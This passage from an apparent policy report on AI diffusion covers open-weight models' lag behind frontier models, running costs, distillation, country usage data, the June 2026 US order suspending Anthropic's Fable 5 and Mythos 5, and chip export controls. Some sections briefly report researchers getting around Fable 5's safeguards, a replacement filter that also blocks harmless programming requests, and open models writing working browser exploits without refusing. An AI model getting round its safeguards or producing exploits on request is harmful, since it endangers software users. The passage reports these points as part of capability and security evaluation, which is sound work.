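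Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did not match that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to attack browser software, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. Still, it completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten tries.

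In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a public test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the index in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which combines several hacking tests, GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the frontier.

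| Source | Date | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models since 2023, general ability | 3.5 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models in 2026, general ability | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
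| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

The table's figures differ because they cover different models and skills and use different counting methods, so they do not show a trend. A reasonable summary is that the best open models trail by three to eight months. Skills that developers have worked on less may take longer to spread. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of following furniture-assembly instructions from photographs.

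These are also lags in possession, because they compare models people can download with models they can't. They don't measure how far developers lag in their ability to produce models. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and Amazon, Google and OpenAI have all published model weights.

### What the same performance costs

Developers behind the frontier compete mostly on price. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model of similar ability released five months later, which cost $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as the comparable GLM-5.2, which came out four months later and cost $6.12.

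The slow estimate that Gundlach and colleagues used in their theory, a ninefold improvement a year, implies that prices fall by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 over four or five months. The fall for GLM-5.2 is close to that, and the fall for DeepSeek is much larger. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a price trend, though, and the tasks that both models always solve are likely to be the easier ones. Part of the fall may also reflect smaller profit margins instead of cheaper computing.

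Users can get much of the saving without an open model. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability. Depending on the test, DeepSeek's model was from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. DeepSeek charges more than OpenAI for new input but only a fifth as much for text the model has already processed, which matters for an agent that rereads its history at every step.

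The discount is smaller close to the frontier, so a buyer who can accept last winter's performance may save far more than one who wants nearly the best. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 in a comparison based on users' votes and cost 40 percent less. In Mozilla's report, the best open model in September was three points behind the leader on one index and also cost 40 percent less.

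### The hardware needed to keep a copy

The best open models are free to download but expensive to run. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 28 times as many as the hospital's model in the earlier example. Even at one byte per parameter, half the usual precision, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need 20 chips. Since servers usually contain eight chips, a hospital would need three.

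Renting those 24 chips all year at $2 per chip-hour costs about $420,000, or $14 per letter if the hospital writes 30,000 letters a year. At DeepSeek's advertised price for output, a thousand-token letter costs about a third of a cent, plus a little for reading the patient's record. Large models often use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computing but not the memory, because all the parameters have to stay loaded. Storing them in fewer bits would reduce the memory needed, at some risk to quality.

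The hospital would do better to share hardware, either by joining other hospitals or by paying a company that hosts open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Fireworks, one such company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A Fireworks customer does not strictly possess the model, but if Fireworks cut off the service, another company could run the same parameters. Customers of a closed model do not have that option once the developer withdraws the model.

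The other way to save money is to wait. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That finding is more than a year old, and the largest open models have grown much larger since. If it still holds, a hospital could run a model with last year's frontier performance on a machine costing a few thousand dollars.

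### How much comes from distillation

American developers object that followers are catching up partly by distilling competitors' models without permission, a form of copying that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid. Distillation itself is common, and Nvidia used it on its own model to make Minitron.

Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting 13 million exchanges. If each had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion tokens, less than 0.3 percent of a training set of 10 trillion. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $400,000, which is very little compared with the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. Distillation of this kind therefore cannot replace the bulk of training, but it can replace some of the expensive material used afterwards, such as worked solutions to hard problems.

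Followers get a lot from their compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Algorithmic progress of 2.8 times a year would explain only about a 1.6-fold saving over that period. Distillation, better data or better engineering may account for some of the rest, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences between the more and less efficient models of a single developer, so an elevenfold difference does not require copying.

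Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks people give distillation too much credit. He points to the market for reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models now learn much of their programming and computer use. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and the sellers later offer them at a steep discount to followers, often in China. If he is right, stopping distillation would slow followers less than its critics hope, because they could still buy much of what the leaders trained on.

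The weak spots of open models offer a little evidence on the other side. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at writing exploits than at other tasks. A model trained on another model's answers learns little where that model refuses to answer, and closed models refuse many requests for exploits. But Kimi K3 would show the same weakness if its developer had put little effort into training it to hack. A clean test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but only the developers could do this, and they have little reason to publish the result.

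Whatever its share, distillation can shorten the time between a leader's release and a follower's, but it cannot by itself put the follower ahead.

### What a lag in months hides

All these estimates compare released models, but Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their best ones, for reasons of safety, cost or competition. If a leader keeps a model to itself for six months and followers match it four months after its release, the true lag is ten months, and nobody outside the company can measure it while the model is unreleased.

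Some biases instead make open models look further behind. AISI did little to get the best out of the open models it tested, so they may be somewhat better than its results suggest. CAISI tested the American models with their external safeguards switched off, but the versions on sale refuse many hacking requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-writing tasks. An attacker may therefore find the open model more useful even if it is months behind.

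The measured gap also depends on which skills the tests cover. Cloutier and colleagues argue that each test reflects the period in which it was designed, so a fixed set of tests gives a misleading history. Lambert expects the leaders to move from programming to fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where more of the training material is private. Open models could then keep up on today's tests while falling behind at the work customers pay most for. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from trying it on a few hundred of its own letters than from any index.

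The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed model can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. When the closed model can manage 12 hours of work, the open model can manage about 7. One doubling later they can manage 24 and 14, so the difference has grown from 5 hours to 10. If the closed models' task length doubled every three months instead, the same lag would make their tasks 2.8 times as long.

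Mozilla's own estimates imply that the lag is shrinking, with open models doubling every 3.9 months. If that trend continued, open models would be ahead in less than a year. This projection warrants similar caution to Dborin's, which pointed to a tie on 3 December.

For some purposes, a model's distance from the frontier hardly matters. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the frontier, but Firefox users were still at risk if an attack reached them before the fix did.

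## Where AI is used: evidence from usage records

People in a country may hardly use AI even if good models are cheap and available there. Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of how many people use *generative AI*, meaning chatbots and similar tools that produce text, images or code. It estimates that almost one in five working-age people worldwide used such a tool in the second quarter of 2026. The United States, whose companies make most of the frontier models, ranked 21st by the share of its working-age population using these tools.

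### How Microsoft counts users

Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data unless their owners refuse. From these data, Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, estimate the share of each country's people aged 15 to 64 who use AI:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a PC or tablet) × (mobile scaling factor)

The first term comes from visits to 19 sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Misra and colleagues count only people with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month, because a rarely used computer provides little information. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the 90 minutes cover all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI. An office worker who asks ChatGPT one question can therefore count as a user. The list omits Doubao, one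 of China's most popular chatbots, and AI features inside office software.

In parts of Europe, most people refuse to share their data. For countries where fewer people than average share, Misra and colleagues combine the observed rate of AI use with the global average. If a country's sharing rate is half the average, the two get equal weight, so an observed 40 percent becomes 30 percent when the global average is 20 percent. This adjustment lowers the estimate for any such country with above-average use, so it probably doesn't explain why Norway and France rank above the United States.

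The second term starts from the number of active Windows devices, which Misra and colleagues divide by Windows' market share. Six million Windows devices and a 60 percent market share imply ten million devices in total. This assumes Mac owners use AI as often as Windows users do. If they use it more, the method understates use in countries with many Macs, such as the United States. Each country then gets a score for devices per person, from 0.1 for the country with the fewest to 1 for those at or above the 90th percentile. Misra and colleagues treat this score as the share of people with a device, although it only compares countries with one another.

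For phones, Misra and colleagues multiply the desktop estimate by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. This assumes that people divide their AI use between phone and computer in the same way as the rest of their browsing. To avoid double-counting people who use AI on both devices, they assume that using it on one is independent of using it on the other. If 20 percent of people use AI on a computer and the traffic ratio is 1.5, the estimate for phones is 30 percent, and the combined estimate is 20 + 30 − 6, or 44 percent. But if everyone who uses AI on a computer also uses it on a phone, the correct total is 30 percent. The method then overestimates by 14 percentage points, much more than the slight overestimate that Misra and colleagues expect.

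Microsoft says it also adjusts for internet access, but the published formula has no separate term for it. In effect, the formula uses device counts and web traffic to account for who is online.

With so many assumptions, the level for any single country is uncertain. Changes over time are more reliable, because most of the errors stay about the same from one period to the next.

### A widening gap, in percentage points

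The first three rows of the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release. The Global North is roughly the world's richer countries, and the Global South is the rest.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North ÷ South |
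|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft warns, but adoption has grown at almost the same proportional rate in both groups, by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South over the whole period. The figures also imply that nearly seven in ten users live in the South, because about four fifths of the world's working-age people do.

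### Makers and users

In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1 percent and Singapore second with 63.4 percent. Norway, Ireland and France were close to 48 percent. The United States rose from 24th to 21st, with 31.3 percent. In the second quarter, it remained 21st with 33.0 percent, while the Emirates reached 73.3 percent, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

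Making frontier models is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for most of a country's adults to use them. The method has weaknesses, but the error would have to be very large for the United States to actually be ahead of the Emirates.

But the ranking does not measure total use. On these figures, about 70 million Americans used AI in early 2026, against some 6 million people in the Emirates. The ranking also compares a country of 340 million people with two small, rich and mostly urban ones. A comparison between cities might be fairer. Anthropic found in 2025 that people in Washington, DC, used its Claude chatbot 3.8 times as much as expected for the city's population, not far below Singapore's 4.6.

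A high rank also doesn't mean that a country possesses the models its people use. Many users in the Emirates probably rely on hosted American services, which the supplier or the American government could withdraw.

Local production matters more where people can't get foreign services. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China. Misra and colleagues report that the estimated share of people in China using AI rose from 8 to 20 percent within months of DeepSeek launching its free assistant there in January 2025, while the American share stayed at around 25 percent. Microsoft has limited data from China, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but such a large jump right after the launch is hard to explain any other way.

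### Few users or light users

Microsoft's measure counts a person who asks for one recipe the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. Anthropic's index measures the amount of use instead. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a value of 1 means average use per working-age person. The table compares this index, from August 2025, with Microsoft's estimates for the first half of that year.

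| Country | People using AI (Microsoft) | Singapore's lead | Claude index (Anthropic) | Singapore's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | – | 4.6 | – |
| Canada | 33.5% | 1.7-fold | 2.9 | 1.6-fold |
| India | 14.2% | 4-fold | 0.27 | 17-fold |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 5-fold | 0.36 | 13-fold |
| Nigeria | 8.7% (regional average) | 7-fold | 0.2 | 23-fold |

Canada is about equally far behind Singapore on both measures, but the poorer countries are much further behind in the amount of use than in the number of users. Some of this could be specific to Claude, which is especially popular with programmers, and users in India may prefer ChatGPT.

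In Anthropic's data, the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of Claude use but has about 4 percent of the world's working-age people. Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea used Claude even more per person, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025).

Chatbots arrived almost at once, but their use is uneven, like that of the older technologies Comin and Mestieri studied. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history, with more than 1.2 billion users in under three years. However, the cables these users needed were already in place, while the first internet users had to wait for them to be laid.

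### Is the difference in intensity shrinking?

OpenAI believes poorer countries are catching up in their use of ChatGPT. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks 144 countries by ChatGPT messages per person and reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed most in the second quarter of 2026. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa, Asia and less developed countries.

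This is compatible with the widening gap in Microsoft's data. If weekly users rise from 1% to 4% of people in a poor country and from 10% to 25% in a rich one, use has grown faster in the poor country, but the gap has widened from 9 to 21 percentage points. A country can also climb several places in a ranking without getting much closer to the leading countries' rate of use.

ChatGPT's share of the global market for AI assistants fell below half in 2026, according to an estimate by the data company Sensor Tower cited in 冯 (2026), *特稿丨格局重塑、技术主权、实体落地*. If people in rich countries are moving to Claude or Gemini, poor countries will catch up in ChatGPT messages even if the gap in total AI use stays the same. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude use remained uneven between countries, while American states were converging fast enough to reach equal use per person in two to five years. The states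 share a language and a currency and have similar infrastructure, so their convergence is a poor guide to what will happen between countries.

Experience may also preserve an early lead. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's data show that people get better results from Claude the longer they use it, which could widen existing inequalities. However, people who get poor results are more likely to quit, so long-term users would look more successful even if nobody learned anything.

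### Trying, paying and delegating

Estimates of the share of people who use AI depend heavily on the definition. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* reports that 54 percent of American adults used AI in January 2026, far above Microsoft's 31.3 percent for the first quarter. The PYMNTS figure rose ten points in a single month. Habits rarely change that fast, so the figure probably depends a good deal on who answered and what they counted as AI.

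Payment would be a better sign that a tool matters to its users, but few figures by country are public. IT Business Net's press release *The UAE's AI Adoption Is a World Record* (2026) reports that the typical business in the Emirates that paid for an AI tool spent 268 dirhams ($73) a month, enough for three or four ordinary $20 subscriptions. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how many businesses pay at all, but it suggests that AI can be widely used in the leading country without heavy spending.

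The biggest differences may be in the use of *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, proposed code changes associated with AI agents rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI grew by less than a fifth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

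Suppose that in one country 700 of every 1,000 people use a chatbot, and each receives five answers of 500 tokens a day. That is 1.75 million tokens a day per 1,000 people. In another country only 310 of every 1,000 people use a chatbot this way, but ten of them also run agents that use a million tokens each per day. The second country uses about 10.8 million tokens a day per 1,000 people, about six times as many, with fewer than half as many users. These numbers are invented, but a country could well rank 21st in users and first in the amount of work it gets from AI.

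The public records are not enough to confirm this for the United States. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, not company accounts, and it omits Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These omissions matter more each year as technical work moves from chatbots to agents.

### Connections, skills, money and language

Lack of internet access explains part of the difference between North and South. Internet access is 90.1 percent in the North and 65.7 percent in the South, according to Microsoft's figures. Among people who are online, about 31 percent use AI in the North and 23 percent in the South. If internet access in the South rose to the North's level and the share of online people using AI there stayed the same, about 21 percent of the South's population would use AI instead of 15.4 percent, closing a little under half of the gap. The real effect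 would probably be smaller, because people still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online.

Misra and colleagues give internet access more weight. They found that in the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with enough data, 23 percent of people online used AI, compared with 20 percent in all other countries. In Zambia, 12 percent of all working-age people used AI, but 34 percent of those online did. They conclude that the main barrier in such places is access, not a lack of demand.

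Some of that apparent demand may come from the method. Because the device score never falls below 0.1, it can raise the estimate for a country with hardly any computers, and dividing by a small online population then magnifies the error. Burundi, an extreme case, has too little data of its own, so its estimate is the East African average of 6.4 percent. Only about 12 percent of its people are online, which implies that 55 percent of its internet users use AI, nearly the same share as in Singapore. Misra and colleagues excluded countries like Burundi from their group of 15, but the same problem may affect some of the 15 to a lesser degree.

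Electricity now reaches 89 percent of people in the South, so a complete lack of it can explain only a small part of the gap. But that figure does not measure how often the power fails, and a clinic that loses power every afternoon cannot rely on a hosted model. Basic digital skills are much less common than electricity, at 48 percent in the South and 70 percent in the North.

Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person tends to have 0.7 percent higher Claude use per person. If that relationship holds over a wide range, a country with ten times the income would use Claude about five times as much per person. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 0.3 percent of average monthly income in Singapore, 10 percent in India and 40 percent in Malawi. Free versions remove this obstacle for light use, but not for agents that run for hours.

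However, income is far from the only factor in how widely a country uses AI. In the first half of 2025, about 25 percent of working-age people in Jordan used AI, compared with 17 percent in Japan, where income per person was more than seven times Jordan's.

AI models' weaker performance in Japanese may have slowed their adoption in Japan. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 70 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test in English but only 50 percent in Japanese. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87 percent in Japanese on a harder test, slightly above its 85 percent in English. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 34 percent in Japan and by 43 percent in South Korea. ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models.

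Microsoft takes this as evidence that improving models' language skills helps AI spread. That is plausible, but over the same period image generation also improved and Japan's national AI policies came into effect. A stronger test would check across many countries whether use grew most where models had improved most in the local language. More than half of ChatGPT's active users already mainly use a language other than English.

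Developers can remove a language barrier from abroad, unlike a missing power line. But they have more reason to do so for Japanese, whose speakers can pay, than for a language whose speakers mostly use the free version.

### How fast organisations change

Most of the records above describe individuals, while much of AI's economic value depends on what organisations do with it. Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Misra and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 78 percent of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. In August 2025, the US Census Bureau found that just under 10 percent of American firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The McKinsey survey counts a multinational as a user if one department has a chatbot, while the Census Bureau's survey includes many very small businesses.

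Countries also rank differently in surveys of firms. In 2024, the European Union's statistics office found that about 28 percent of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 10 percent of French ones. Yet Microsoft estimates that a far larger share of people use AI in France than in Denmark. French workers may be using chatbots without their employers' involvement, or Microsoft may be underestimating Danish use because too few Danes share their data.

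The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to remain slow to adopt AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Companies can improve models within months, but organisations then have to rearrange jobs, retrain people, settle who is liable for mistakes and sometimes wait for a change in the law. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners stopped using them as a replacement for the central steam engine and redesigned the factory floor around many small motors. In fields such as medicine, the need for testing and regulation slows adoption further, however capable the model is.

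Narayanan and Kapoor also question the evidence for rapid adoption. They cite a survey that found about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey is old by AI standards, and agents have spread since then, but how many people use AI still differs from how many hours they use it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI before using it themselves. It pointed out that many doctors already consulted chatbots about clinical decisions, though medicine is one of the fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest. A second reply is that AI may make its own adoption easier. A factory owner had to work out a new layout alone, but a capable AI agent could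 learn a company's procedures, write the missing software and train the staff. New companies could also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals.

The best evidence for these replies comes from software, where the use of agents grew 28-fold in ten months. But software is probably the easiest case, because programmers can test an agent's work within minutes and undo its mistakes, and many of them enjoy trying new tools. The record so far is therefore consistent with fast adoption where errors do little harm and are easy to detect. It gives much weaker support for expecting the same speed in courts, power stations or hospitals, where a wrong dose can't be undone.

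The faster a country adopts AI, the more it loses by being behind the frontier. A hospital that needs three years to change how it writes discharge letters loses almost nothing by using a four-month-old model. If agents can reorganise an office in a few weeks, a four-month lag matters much more, and so does the number of agents a country can run.

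## When access to AI or chips is withheld

A country that reorganizes its offices around a foreign model risks losing access to it. This risk was mostly hypothetical until June 2026. That month, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and about five hours later the models were unavailable to everyone.

### From a limited release to a shutdown

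In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to organisations that would use it to find and fix software weaknesses. Fortune (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first recipients, along with roughly 40 organisations that maintain critical software. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of the countries, all friendly to the United States, including Germany, India, Japan and the Netherlands.

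On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report from 10:29 that evening, confirms that the models were already offline. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc,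 2026) says several accounts describe the order as the first export control on specific AI models rather than on hardware.

The government feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, and it acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

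The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to what it called "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the department wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, in a letter quoted by *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) confirmed the news with reports from three wire agencies. Fable 5 was back on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about Mythos access for its foreign partners.

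OpenAI had meanwhile limited its own newest models. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), the company said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. It presented this as a short-term step it chose to take. Winter-Levy and two co-authors, in the Carnegie Endowment article *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), write instead that the government barred a public release and later relented.

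### What buyers of older technologies did not face

When a supplier of an older technology stopped selling, buyers could usually still rely on earlier purchases or contracts. Foreign utilities kept their existing contracts when the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium in 1974, and Russian airlines kept flying the Boeings they already had after sales stopped. Fable's users, by contrast, had lost all access to it by the evening of 12 June.

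Software companies had cut off foreigners before. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites Adobe's decision to suspend its services in Venezuela in 2019, after an American executive order, and the case of a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services under sanctions. Those measures targeted one country or one person, whereas the June order applied to everyone who was not American.

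The council also warns that hosting American services in French data centres would not protect France from a cutoff, though it might help in negotiations. The supplier can disable its software wherever the chips are. A country that attracts data centres therefore gains less independence than it may expect.

A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have noticed nothing on 12 June. One that runs the model on chips rented from an American cloud company may still lose access to them. A government can also stop a developer from publishing the next version, which would leave hospitals with a working model that slowly falls behind.

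The June cutoff was also mild. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and users could go back to Opus 4.8, which had been its best public model until that week. They lost only Fable 5's improvements over Opus 4.8, and for less than three weeks. An order covering every American model for a year would do far more harm, and the June cutoff doesn't show how well hospitals or banks would cope with that.

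Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Customers had no say in the change and could not keep the old version. An owner of an open-weight model can refuse an update, including one that would make the model safer.

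### How governments and companies responded

European politicians reacted within days (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports similar alarm in Canada and the Netherlands. Semafor found European leaders united in wanting the continent to develop its own frontier models.

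It is much harder to say what any of them have done about it. The European Commission's main plan for technological independence dates from 3 June, nine days before the order. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and expects €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade, but has not settled where the money will come from. That is about $49 billion a year for chips, cloud services and AI together, or roughly a sixteenth of what Epoch AI expects the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026. Only about 10 percent of the cloud contracts covered by the proposed rules would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement.

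Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share the cost of computing capacity by pooling it with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that several acting together could keep some freedom of choice. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, would rather see Europe build smaller, more efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth an all-out race. Her advice is sensible for writing discharge letters, but a few points may matter a great deal when defending a network against someone with a better model.

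The French council recommends that companies that buy AI keep an up-to-date assessment of what they would lose in a cutoff. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) also treats the shutdown as a lesson for European executives. The suppliers began cooperating more closely with the American government. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and to assign staff to its research priorities. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. These steps may prevent another sudden recall, but they also give the American government more influence over models that foreigners use.

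Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes that the United States used a "kill switch" on its allies. He argues that Europe was not the target of the order, whether it was a legitimate response to a security concern or a disproportionate one. Americans lost access too, which supports him. His argument matters for predicting whether Washington would cut off allies on purpose, but a hospital that relies on the model loses access whatever the motive.

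### Models and findings that stay inside the company

A supplier can also withhold a model before anyone depends on it. This causes less disruption than a recall, because customers keep what they have, but it gives the chosen partners a head start. Withholding has also become more selective. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly while at first reserving the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. Two customers can therefore get different capabilities from a model with the same name, a difference that counts of users or of countries where the model is available don't measure.

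Companies also have models that no customer can use, and they choose which results from those models to share. Because customers can't try the models themselves, they have no way of knowing what else a company has learned from them.

In July 2026 Anthropic chose to publish two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had discovered with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. A company that found a weakness in algorithms already in use would have good reason to keep the details secret.

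But such secrecy would put everyone else at a disadvantage. A foreign bank that wanted to know whether its systems were vulnerable would have to rely on what the company and the American government chose to tell it. It could not find out by buying a subscription or downloading a model. The secret might not last, since a competitor with a similar model could find the same weakness.

### Chip controls on China

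The June order relied on a procedure that the Commerce Department already used for chips. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department's authority probably came from a 2018 law that lets it tell a company, by private letter, that a particular export needs a licence. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a wider rule, but it had never applied one to all foreigners everywhere.

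The public chip rules began in October 2022. They use a performance score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The 2022 US rule required a licence to export a chip to China if it scored 4,800 or more for computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or faster. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Nvidia responded to the rule with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections to other chips, and sold it legally in China until the rules changed in October 2023.

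| Date | American decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that are both fast and quickly connected, and on chipmaking equipment | China loses the H100; Nvidia sells it the H800 |
| October 2023 | Connection speed no longer matters | China loses the H800; Nvidia designs the H20, which scores about 2,400 |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Chinese chip designers lose foreign suppliers |
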